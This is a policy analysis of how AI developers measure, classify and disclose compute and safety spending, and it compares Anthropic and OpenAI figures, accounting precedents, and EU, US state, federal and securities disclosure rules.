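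Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. This resembles the American rule on charity mailings, which puts doubtful costs in the less flattering category. It is a good default, but someone still has to decide whether an experiment serves both aims equally or leans slightly towards safety.

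The 6% is a share of research computing, which excludes computing that serves customers. If research took 60% of Anthropic's computing, for example, safety work would take 3.6% of the total. Some press accounts missed this distinction. Scripps News and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, both described the figures as 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources, going to "safety monitoring".

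The 12% figure caused more confusion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research computing that AI-driven research used. Soni, Mint, Business Today and The Indian Express all treat it as the share of AI-driven research computing that went to safety, so EconoTimes probably misread it. On their reading, AI-driven research could have used up to about half of all research computing, rather than 12%, before its safety work alone exceeded the overall 6%.

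It isn't clear why the share is higher for research done by AI. Anthropic may assign more of its agents to safety, or the agents may use more compute on safety projects than people do. Chan and colleagues worry that safety research will be harder to automate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. The 12% is slight evidence against that, though it measures how much compute the agents used, not how much they found out.

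One week is also a small sample. A developer that does most of its testing just before a release will report a high share in those weeks and a low one afterwards. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, which will help if the weeks it reports are spread across the year.

Constantin reports that OpenAI's overhead of about 20%, from August 2026, applies only to the work its new monitoring system covers, which is the company's riskiest. If the covered work uses 100 units, monitoring adds 20, which is 17% of the combined total. If the covered work is 30% of everything OpenAI runs, monitoring is just under 6% of the company's new total. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, so the company would bear the cost.

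In September 2026, Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10% of compute had moved to safety. This figure is a change, so readers would need the starting level to calculate safety's total share. A company that started at 2% would now be at 7 to 12%, and one that started at 10% would be at 15 to 20%. Adding the August overhead to Chen's figure could also count the same monitoring twice.

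| Figure | What it covers | What it is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety work, with ties counted as capability | Computing for AI research in one week |
| Anthropic, 12% | The same | Computing for research carried out by AI in that week |
| OpenAI, about 20% | One new monitoring system | Computing for the work it monitors |
| OpenAI, 5 to 10% | Computing moved to safety | OpenAI's compute; the figure is a shift, not a level |

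Even with the definitions side by side, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's share went up by more than Anthropic's whole safety programme.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known safety share is one that OpenAI pledged in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this effort over the next four years.

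OpenAI's promise had several possible meanings. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year by July 2023, and its computing then tripled every year. Over four years it would use 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 in total.

| Reading of the pledge | Units for the team over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 80 | 2% |
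| 20% of each year's computing | 800 | 20% |

The words "secured to date" fit the first two readings better than the third, but many people remembered the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing. A company could therefore meet the exact terms of its pledge while giving the team a fortieth of the computing the public expected.

By most accounts the team didn't get even the smaller amounts. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, less than a year after creating it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its computing had never come close to 20%. These people were anonymous and some may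 have left on bad terms, but Leike's public statement supports their account.

OpenAI later described the pledge differently. In the summer of 2024, after American senators asked about it, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This wasn't a complete reversal, because the original announcement had also mentioned safety work by other teams. But the 20% could now include refusal training, monitoring and anything else OpenAI regarded as safety, and it no longer referred to the compute secured by July 2023. Under so broad a definition, the company might already have been meeting its commitment while the researchers it was meant for had too little compute.

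Measuring safety spending by team wouldn't have solved the problem. When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it said it would spread the work across its other research groups. A rule that counted only a named safety team would have shown safety spending falling to zero, even if every researcher had continued the same work. Such a rule would also let a company raise its reported share by renaming a department.

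If OpenAI had stated the pledge in GPU-hours, with a timetable and a list of eligible projects, the company or its critics could have shown whether it kept the pledge. Because it didn't, people can still argue three years later about what the company promised.

### Praised and left out of the total

A developer that classes more of its work as safety will look more responsible, much as a charity looks better with a higher programme ratio. It could also report a lower compute total for a model under Casper and colleagues' approach, which would exclude work that only reduces risks to society.

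Suppose a law applies to models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a developer used 1.04 × 10²⁶. If it classes 8% of that as pure safety work on doubtful grounds, its reported total falls to 9.6 × 10²⁵ and the law no longer applies. The same decision adds eight percentage points to the safety share it can advertise, and the developer loses nothing by making it.

Casper and colleagues limit this by requiring that exempt work have no effect on capability. A strict reading would exclude the feedback training that made GPT-3 more helpful, and probably most refusal training done in a mixed run. But the developer's staff would make the first judgement, and an experiment's effect on capability may not be clear for months.

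Counting safety work in the compute total and also showing it on a separate line would be simpler than exempting it. The case for an exemption is that a company shouldn't come under heavier regulation because it did more safety research. But the exemption would make little difference to most honest developers. OpenAI's feedback training added under 2% to GPT-3's compute, and Anthropic's safety work took 6% of its research computing. Both are far smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission tolerates in a reported total. An exemption would therefore protect only the few models that fall just above a threshold, while giving every developer a reason to label other work as safety.

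A company trying to sell shares might instead prefer investors to see a small figure for safety spending. Anthropic warns in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled staff, The Indian Express reports, though the prospectus gives no figure for that research. Anthropic's rule on ties also shows that a developer can choose the less flattering option voluntarily. The incentives still make inflated figures likely, but they don't prove that any particular figure is inflated.

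### When better models look like safer ones

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to detect it in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They combined each language model's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how strongly results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score across many models.

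Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. More capable models did better on widely used tests of truthfulness and moral understanding, and scores on these tests also rose with training compute. A developer could therefore report progress on them by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. But more capable models got worse safety scores on a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and they weren't reliably harder to trick into breaking their rules.

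This could help to classify spending. If a project's only measurable result is a higher score on a test where scores rise with general capability anyway, there is a good case for counting it as capability work. There is a better case for counting a project as safety work if it makes a model harder to misuse at the same level of capability.

The method has limits as an accounting rule. A correlation between models doesn't show why any one of them improved, and a more capable model may really be more truthful. Accountants must also classify costs when the company incurs them, usually before anyone knows the results. Useful safety research often fails, and a rule based only on results would classify the failures as something else. The method would work better for checking old classifications than for making new ones.

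### Counting research by purpose

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in research statistics since 1963, when experts met in Frascati, Italy, to discuss the first version of the OECD's Frascati Manual. National statistical agencies use the manual to decide what businesses, universities and public bodies should report as research and development.

To count as research and development under the 2015 edition of the OECD's Frascati Manual, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Building and testing a prototype normally counts, but routine quality control doesn't. The first three phases of a drug trial count, but a trial after approval counts only if it leads to a further scientific or technological advance.

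The criteria would sort AI safety work quite well, but they would count less of it than most companies would want. Alignment research would usually qualify. Inventing a new test for dangerous capabilities would qualify, but running an established test on every new model probably wouldn't. Designing a monitoring system would qualify, but operating it wouldn't. Routine refusal training and ordinary security and policy work wouldn't qualify either. The hypothetical developer, whose safety share was 20% of its research compute under a broad definition, would report 4 units of alignment research and perhaps one or two of testing and monitoring, or about 5%. That figure would be a reasonable measure of safety research, but it would leave out much of the work that protects the public from day to day.

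The OECD also classifies government research budgets by objective, such as health, defence or energy. An earlier edition of the manual, from 2002, distinguished a project's purpose from its content and treated purpose as more fundamental. If an agriculture ministry pays for fuel cells to provide power in remote forests, the purpose is forestry and the content is energy. Judged by purpose, a study of a model's inner workings would count as safety if the developer paid for it to detect deception, and as product development if the aim was to fix a coding error.

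The purpose of research is easier to establish when a government funds it, because the ministry that pays has a remit and often doesn't do the research itself. An AI company pays for its own research and can describe the aim however it likes. Businesses also have little reason to exaggerate in an ordinary statistical survey, because the agency publishes only totals and keeps each company's answers confidential. They would have more reason to exaggerate a safety share published under their own names.

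Definitions of research have proved less reliable where money depends on them. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a policy that cut a company's tax rate if it spent more than a set proportion of its revenue on research. They estimated that 24% of the research spending companies reported was other expenses relabelled as research. Many companies did this despite having a legal definition to follow and tax officials to worry about.

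The Frascati practice of reporting both spending and staff time would be easy to copy. The OECD asks for staff time in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. Using both measures would stop a developer from looking careless about safety because its safety researchers use few chips, or generous because one monitoring system uses many.

### Counting only the extra cost

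The US Census Bureau used the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey to ask manufacturing plants what they spent to reduce pollution. It ran the survey every year from 1973 to 1994 except 1987, and again for 1999 and 2005. The answers for 2005 implied that American manufacturers spent $5.9 billion on investment and $20.7 billion on operating costs to reduce pollution.

Some of the spending was easy to identify. A chimney filter only catches pollution, so its full cost counts. Equipment that makes a product and also pollutes less was harder, so the survey asked for the difference between what the plant spent and what it would have spent without environmental considerations. If a clean furnace cost $10 million and an ordinary one $8 million, the plant should report $2 million.

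This rule deals with dual-purpose work better than the Frascati Manual does, because it doesn't require anyone to choose a single main purpose. Suppose 3 of the invented developer's 5 units of monitoring would have been worth running just to catch fraud and protect the company's own systems. Only the other 2 would count as safety. The engineer who built a tool to stop a coding assistant deleting files would add nothing to the safety total if the company would have built the tool anyway to please customers. Extra cost is also closer to what the public wants to know, which is how much a company gives up for safety.

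Someone has to estimate what the alternative would have cost. A plant manager in 1975 could look up the price of a dirtier furnace, but that became harder once manufacturers stopped making them. AI developers would have the same problem sooner. No large company would now sell a chatbot that had never been trained to refuse anything, so developers could only guess what one would have cost to make. They might decide that all refusal training is now a normal cost of doing business, and the most widely adopted safety practices would then disappear from the figures.

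Economists have tested the pollution figures against plants' total costs, with very different results. *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation* (Joshi, Krishnan and Lave, 2001) found that in American steel mills, an extra dollar of visible environmental cost went with a rise of $10 to $11 in total costs, most of which the mills had recorded elsewhere. *The Cost of Environmental Protection* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2001) covered a wider range of industries and estimated a rise of 82 cents, with a large margin of error, so the reported costs may have been about right or even a little too high.

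Steel may be unusual, and the studies used different methods. But respondents were answering a government survey about physical equipment, with detailed instructions, and economists still couldn't agree whether they had missed most of the cost. A developer estimating the extra cost of its safety work would have less information to base its figure on and a stronger motive to choose a high number.

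When the Census Bureau redesigned the survey form for 1999 after a five-year gap, Becker and Shadbegian (2005) had to work out in *A Change of PACE* how far the new answers could be compared with the old ones. AI companies will need to revise their definitions much more often, as new kinds of safety work appear. Each time a developer does so, it should recalculate the previous year's figure under the new definition and publish both. Otherwise, a rise from 6% to 9% could mean that the developer moved computing to safety, or only that it started to count refusal training.

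## What must developers already disclose?

Of the main AI laws enacted by the end of 2026, only the European Union's requires developers to record how much compute they used to train a model, and that figure is not made public. American states use compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but don't require those developers to report it. None of these laws requires a figure for safety spending. The best public information about what a developer spends comes from disclosures required by accounting and stock-market rules, which are meant for investors and have no category for safety.

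### European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by 2 August 2025, so Meta doesn't yet have to document Llama 3.1 405B.

Under Annex XI of the Act, a developer's technical documentation must include the computing used to train the model (the annex's suggested unit is FLOP), the training time, and the energy consumption, which the developer can estimate from the computing if it isn't known. The developer must keep this documentation up to date and provide it on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers of free, open-source models don't need the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

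Companies that build products on a model are entitled to less information, and so is the public. The companies get a separate set of facts, listed in Annex XII, which includes the number of parameters but not the training compute. They could estimate the compute with the standard formula if they also knew the number of training tokens, but the Act doesn't entitle them to that number. The public gets a summary of the training data.

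The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, as counted under the Commission's rules. The two weeks start earlier if the developer knows that the model will pass the threshold, which it usually does because companies plan large training runs in advance. The developer must include the information that shows the model meets the threshold, and can argue that the model still doesn't pose systemic risk.

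The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and its number of users. It could designate a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run used about a third of the threshold, but it would have to argue that the model poses systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not show how much compute each one used.

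The Act doesn't specify a layout for the documentation, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply, does. Its Model Documentation Form is the closest thing to an official template for reporting training compute. Developers give the total to two significant figures and describe how they measured or estimated it. They also state how long training took and how much energy it used, in megawatt-hours. The rounding would turn AI21 Labs' 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP into 6.0 × 10²³, which is still more precise than the Commission's 30% tolerance justifies.

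Developers that sign the code agree to keep the form for ten years. The code encourages them to consider publishing some or all of it, but they don't have to. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to meet Annex XI, but they can choose their own format.

The safety chapter comes closer than anything else in EU law to a rule on safety spending. Developers of models with systemic risk promise that the people responsible for managing those risks will have appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. They also promise adequate compute for the teams that test the models. But the code doesn't set an amount, and developers don't have to report what they provided. A developer whose safety team complained of a compute shortage, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, could sign this promise and still maintain that the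 team's resources were appropriate.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own ways of managing risk, making them disclose the evidence, and giving officials the means to check it. The aim is to give lawmakers better evidence for future policy.

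California's law covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so post-training can take a model over the threshold. The statute doesn't specify how to treat synthetic data, teacher models or discarded runs, which leaves developers near the threshold some choice about what to count. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, which would be an opportunity to settle these questions.

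The strictest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is a more dependable test than compute because accountants already have rules for measuring it and auditors routinely check it.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use, and a summary of the risk assessments. The developer can black out trade secrets if it explains why. It can meet all these requirements without stating how many FLOP it used, how many people work on safety, or what their work costs.

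The law doesn't give officials a routine way to see which developers are close to the threshold. A developer that calculates 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its model can conclude that it isn't covered and never tell anyone the number. Publishing a framework shows only that a company thinks it has crossed the threshold or wants to look responsible.

Some information goes only to the government. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, offers a common standard for such reports that would suit California, New York and the EU's code. The guide covers safeguards and remaining risks, and reserves most details about insider threats for regulators.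 It suggests that developers could meet several governments' requirements with one report, as INPAS is meant to let charities do with their funders. The governments would have to ask for compute figures before a common format for those figures could do the same.

SB 53 may still affect what companies say voluntarily about safety spending. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could arguably break this rule by making up the share of its spending that goes to safety, but probably not by using a generous definition of safety spending, since the law doesn't define the term.

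New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, its thresholds are nearly the same as those in California's law, at 10²⁶ operations for the model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law doesn't require them to report a compute total or a safety budget.

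The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, and it defined how to calculate that cost. A developer would count only the final training run, as DeepSeek did for its $5.576 million figure, and price it at the average published rate for cloud computing in the United States when the run began. With a standard price, two companies that used the same computing would report the same cost even if one had negotiated a discount. The amendments replaced the compute-cost test with the revenue test, which removed the definition before anyone had to use it.

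Illinois has followed California with SB 315. Singer and colleagues list Illinois and New York as having adopted a framework inspired by California's SB 53. A law built on that model would cover risk management, not amounts, so SB 315 probably doesn't require developers to disclose training compute or safety spending either.

### The federal rules that lapsed

The US government briefly asked developers for figures. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

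The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. They didn't have to report what any of this cost.

Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report the location and total computing power of each one. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Officials could therefore have used these reports to judge who was able to train a frontier model, even if a developer hadn't disclosed a particular run. Current American laws don't give officials this information.

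In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter about relevant activities, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The answers would have been confidential. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

The proposal never became final. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. He could end the federal compute reports without Congress because they rested on an executive order. American charities' annual tax form has lasted since the 1940s, partly because it rests on a statute that only Congress can repeal.

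### What accounting rules require

*How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, confirms that US accounting rules (GAAP) contain no AI-specific standard. Companies have to apply older rules on research, software and other intangible assets to their AI spending.

The main disclosure rule is ASC 730, FASB's standard on research and development. It defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that might lead to a new or better product, and development as turning that knowledge into a plan or design. A company normally records these costs as an expense when it incurs them, even if the work later produces something valuable. It must also disclose its total research and development expense for each period its accounts cover.

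That total includes much more than training compute, and it can leave some training out. Under the rules Crowe describes, fine-tuning a model to test whether an approach works counts as research. Once a company has chosen the model, method and data and committed the money, it may be able to treat further runs as building software for its own use, recording the cost as an asset and spreading it over several years. Two companies running the same kind of job on the same chips can therefore report it differently, one as an expense this year and the other over the next five years. The period in which a company can do this is often short for new or unproven technology, so most frontier research probably still counts as an immediate expense.

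Crowe's guide is mainly for companies that adapt and use AI, but its advice on records would suit a frontier developer too. A company that wants to treat some of its computing costs as an asset needs usage logs and a record of each run to support the split between asset and expense. Without reliable tracking, it should expense all of them. It can include staff costs in the asset only for time spent directly on the project, and it needs time records to show this. Charities often lacked such records when they divided salaries between purposes, but some companies will already keep them for reasons unrelated to safety.

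None of this produces a total for safety spending, which would be spread across several lines of the accounts and couldn't be separated from the other spending in any of them. Alignment research would usually count as research and development. Routine quality control doesn't count as research and development, so the cost of monitoring a product in use would probably appear with the other costs of serving customers. Policy staff would normally fall under general administration, and security could appear almost anywhere.

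FASB's ASU 2024-03, issued in November 2024, will require public companies to break down each main expense line in the income statement in more detail. They must show how much of each line went on certain types of cost, including employee pay, depreciation, amortisation and purchases of inventory, and describe what makes up the rest. The rule applies to annual accounts for years that start after 15 December 2026, so most companies will first publish the breakdown in early 2028.

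This is close to the grid that American charities publish. Businesses will start reporting this way more than thirty years after welfare charities did. FASB chose the types of cost, but each company largely chooses the purposes it reports them under, so a developer could have lines for research, sales and administration, and none for safety.

The new breakdown also won't show compute consistently. Suppose two developers each report $1 billion of research expense, made up of $400 million for staff and $600 million for computing. If the first owns its chips, most of the $600 million appears as depreciation. If the second rents from a cloud company, the $600 million goes into the remainder, where the developer might mention cloud services without giving the amount. The breakdown would at least separate staff pay from other costs, which Epoch AI couldn't do for Anthropic.

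Private companies don't have to publish any of this. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 reached the public through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the *Financial Times* verified them. The accounts showed costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. That gives a rough idea of OpenAI's compute spending, but it comes from a leak that may never be repeated.

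### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made these disclosures when it sold shares to the public. It filed a confidential draft in June 2026, which Reuters described in September, and published the full prospectus on 26 October. It added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, declared the registration effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed two days later, according to a further announcement from Anthropic (2026).

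The prospectus reports computing and infrastructure costs on one line. The 2025 figure comes from The Indian Express, citing Reuters, and the figure for the first half of 2026 comes from the same newspaper's report on the October filing. The later figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra.

| Period | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
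|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $4.59 billion | 160% |
| January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.29 billion | 55% |
| July to September 2026 | $9.86 billion | $16.96 billion | 58% |
| January to September 2026 | $18.81 billion | $33.24 billion | 57% |

The amendment shows the same trend. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than in the same period of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts total operating expenses for those months at $34.5 billion, so computing and infrastructure made up about 55% of them.

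These numbers are much better than what outsiders had before. In December 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's total expenses for that year at $9.7 billion, and expected this to be close to the final result. The prospectus showed $12.65 billion, so even a careful estimate based on good reporting missed almost a quarter of the costs. Part of the gap may come from depreciation and similar items, which the press figures left out.

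Spending is still a poor measure of how much computing Anthropic did. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. That was about half of its $9.86 billion computing bill for the quarter. If the short-term price was, say, 50% higher, Anthropic got only as much computing as $8.2 billion would have bought at its long-term prices. A reader who treated the full bill as a measure of activity would overestimate the growth in computing.

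The cost line also combines training, other research and serving customers. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic manages chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. This makes it harder for outsiders to convert the cost into FLOP or split it by purpose. In charity terms, Anthropic has published the cost by type but not by function.

Unlike the AI laws, the amendment offers information about the future. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in purchase and lease contracts, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Around $70 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Actual spending may differ from the total because some contracts depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver and, according to The Indian Express (2026), either side can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements early. But the total still gives competitors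 and regulators a better idea of how fast Anthropic expects to grow than any FLOP figure for a finished model.

The September draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express. BusinessToday's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'* says instead that the draft did not disclose spending on "AI research". The Indian Express's version is more likely to be right, because ASC 730 requires disclosure of total research and development spending, but not of spending on safety research.

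The public versions still don't seem to include a figure for safety spending. The Indian Express' detailed account of the October filing doesn't mention one, and neither does Sacra's summary of the amendment. Journalists would probably have noticed a figure, given how much attention Anthropic's position on safety has attracted, but they could have missed it in such a long document.

A safety figure might well interest investors. If research used 60% of Anthropic's computing and 6% of that went to safety, as in the sample week in July, the safety share of nine months' computing would have cost about $680 million, more than the company's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. The 60% is an assumption and one week may not be typical, but the amount is probably large enough to affect the company's financial results.

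The filing does describe some sacrifices for safety that don't appear as spending. Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and it suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Stricter enforcement would reduce this revenue, so the estimate suggests how expensive one kind of safety measure could be.

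Investors learn even less about what Anthropic is doing from its risk warnings. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns in the amendment that it may soon meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, which would trigger extra safety measures under its policy. The warning is useful, but it doesn't include a budget for those measures. The blogger thezvi, who read the October filing closely, thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. Securities lawyers usually encourage that tone, so it may not be much evidence of what Anthropic will do.

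As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish accounts every quarter. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that it isn't an "emerging growth company", a status that lets smaller newcomers delay adopting new accounting rules, so it will have to apply ASU 2024-03 from its 2027 accounts. Those accounts should show how much of its reported computing expense is depreciation on equipment it owns, but Anthropic won't have to disclose how much went to training or safety.

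### Voluntary reporting

Several voluntary schemes cover more than the laws do, or at least cover different information. The Hiroshima Process began in 2023, when the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire for organisations to report how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

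One of the questionnaire's seven sections covers research and investment in AI safety. The questionnaire is the only official form described here that asks developers about safety investment as a separate topic. It asks how an organisation supports this work but not how much it spends. A developer can answer with a list of papers, grants and partnerships, which readers can't compare with another developer's list. Adding a line for staff numbers and computing would make the answers far more useful, though some companies might then stop answering.

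The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* puts more pressure on companies by scoring what they publish. It distinguishes compute for the final run from compute for the whole project, which none of the laws does. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the companies and criteria changed. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The largest developers still do not disclose their compute, despite the public scoring.

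The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies on their safety practices, and its Summer 2026 edition failed three of them. A panel of experts decides the grades using public information and companies' answers to a survey. Readers can use the grades to identify a company that publishes almost nothing about safety, but the grades can't replace a spending figure. Each grade covers many practices, so a company could double its safety budget without changing its grade.

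### What each regime leaves empty

California and New York don't require developers to disclose training compute or safety spending, and Illinois probably doesn't either. The EU requires them to disclose compute, but only to officials. Of the frameworks compared here, only the Hiroshima Process covers safety spending, and it calls for a description instead of an amount.

| Regime | Compute | Safety spending | Audience | Penalty |
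|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training total; notification above 10²⁵ FLOP | Empty | AI Office and national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Total to two significant figures, with the method | Empty; promises appropriate resources | AI Office and national authorities | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Empty; 10²⁶ operations only decides who is covered | Empty | Public and Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
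| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Empty; same threshold | Empty | Public and Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably empty | Probably empty | Public and state officials | Civil penalties |
| US federal order, 2023 to 2025 | Cluster capacity and planned training | Empty | Commerce Department | Lapsed |
| US company accounts | Dollars, if the company gives computing its own line | Empty; research total only | Public, for listed companies | SEC action and investor lawsuits |
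| Hiroshima Process | Empty | Description without an amount | Public | None |

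## Can anyone check the reported figures?

A listed company's auditor checks what the company paid for computing. Only the developer and its suppliers hold the records needed to check how much computing the developer did, and why. Most of these records already exist, because data centres need them to bill customers and keep expensive chips busy.

### Evidence about compute

Developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, whose records offer a check on the developer's own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes what these companies already record for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. It concludes that they could estimate how much computing a customer's large training run took. Each kind of evidence leaves something out:

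| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | What the developer paid and for how many chip-hours | What the chips did, or anything about chips the developer owns |
| Chip allocation logs | Who had which chips, and when | How hard the chips worked |
| Utilisation and power readings | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Which model the work was for |
| Job scheduler records | Who ran each job, on how many chips, for how long | Whether the job's label is honest |
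| Outside estimates | Rough totals that don't depend on the developer's records | How the developer divided its computing |

The most detailed records come from the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, but the developer's own staff usually write the labels in them. An auditor can partly check a label against how the chips behaved. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that frontier training has a recognisable pattern, with many chips running steadily near their top speed and exchanging data in particular ways. An auditor can spot this pattern without access to the developer's code, but according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, checking which model or data a job used currently requires access to confidential material.

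Electricity bills are useful for checking reported chip-hours because they come from another company. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, then 500 million chip-hours should use about 700 gigawatt-hours. A bill for half that would mean many of the chips sat idle or the developer overstated its hours.

Outside estimates are the only evidence available without anyone's cooperation, but they are rough. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 costs missed almost a quarter of the total. Chan and colleagues add that estimates based on spending can't track in detail how a company uses its computing power.

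Compute records are less independent at a company such as Google, which develops models in its own data centres. An auditor there would have to rely more on chip purchases and electricity bills.

### From a bill to a ceiling

Suppose a developer's cloud bill for the year is $1 billion, at $2 per chip-hour. That buys 500 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives the total:

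(500 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds) × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

On these assumptions, the developer can't have used those chips to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP that year. But the maximum falls to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% utilisation, or to 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips cost $3 an hour. An auditor therefore needs the contracts as well as the bill, especially at a company like Anthropic, which pays much more for short-term computing.

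The bill doesn't show what the chips were used for. The same computing could have trained one enormous model, trained seven models with just over 10²⁶ FLOP each, or only answered customers' questions.

A ceiling can show that a developer reported too much compute, but developers are more likely to report too little, to avoid a legal threshold. If the developer in the example trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reported 9 × 10²⁵, both numbers would fit under the ceiling, so the check would not reveal the false report.

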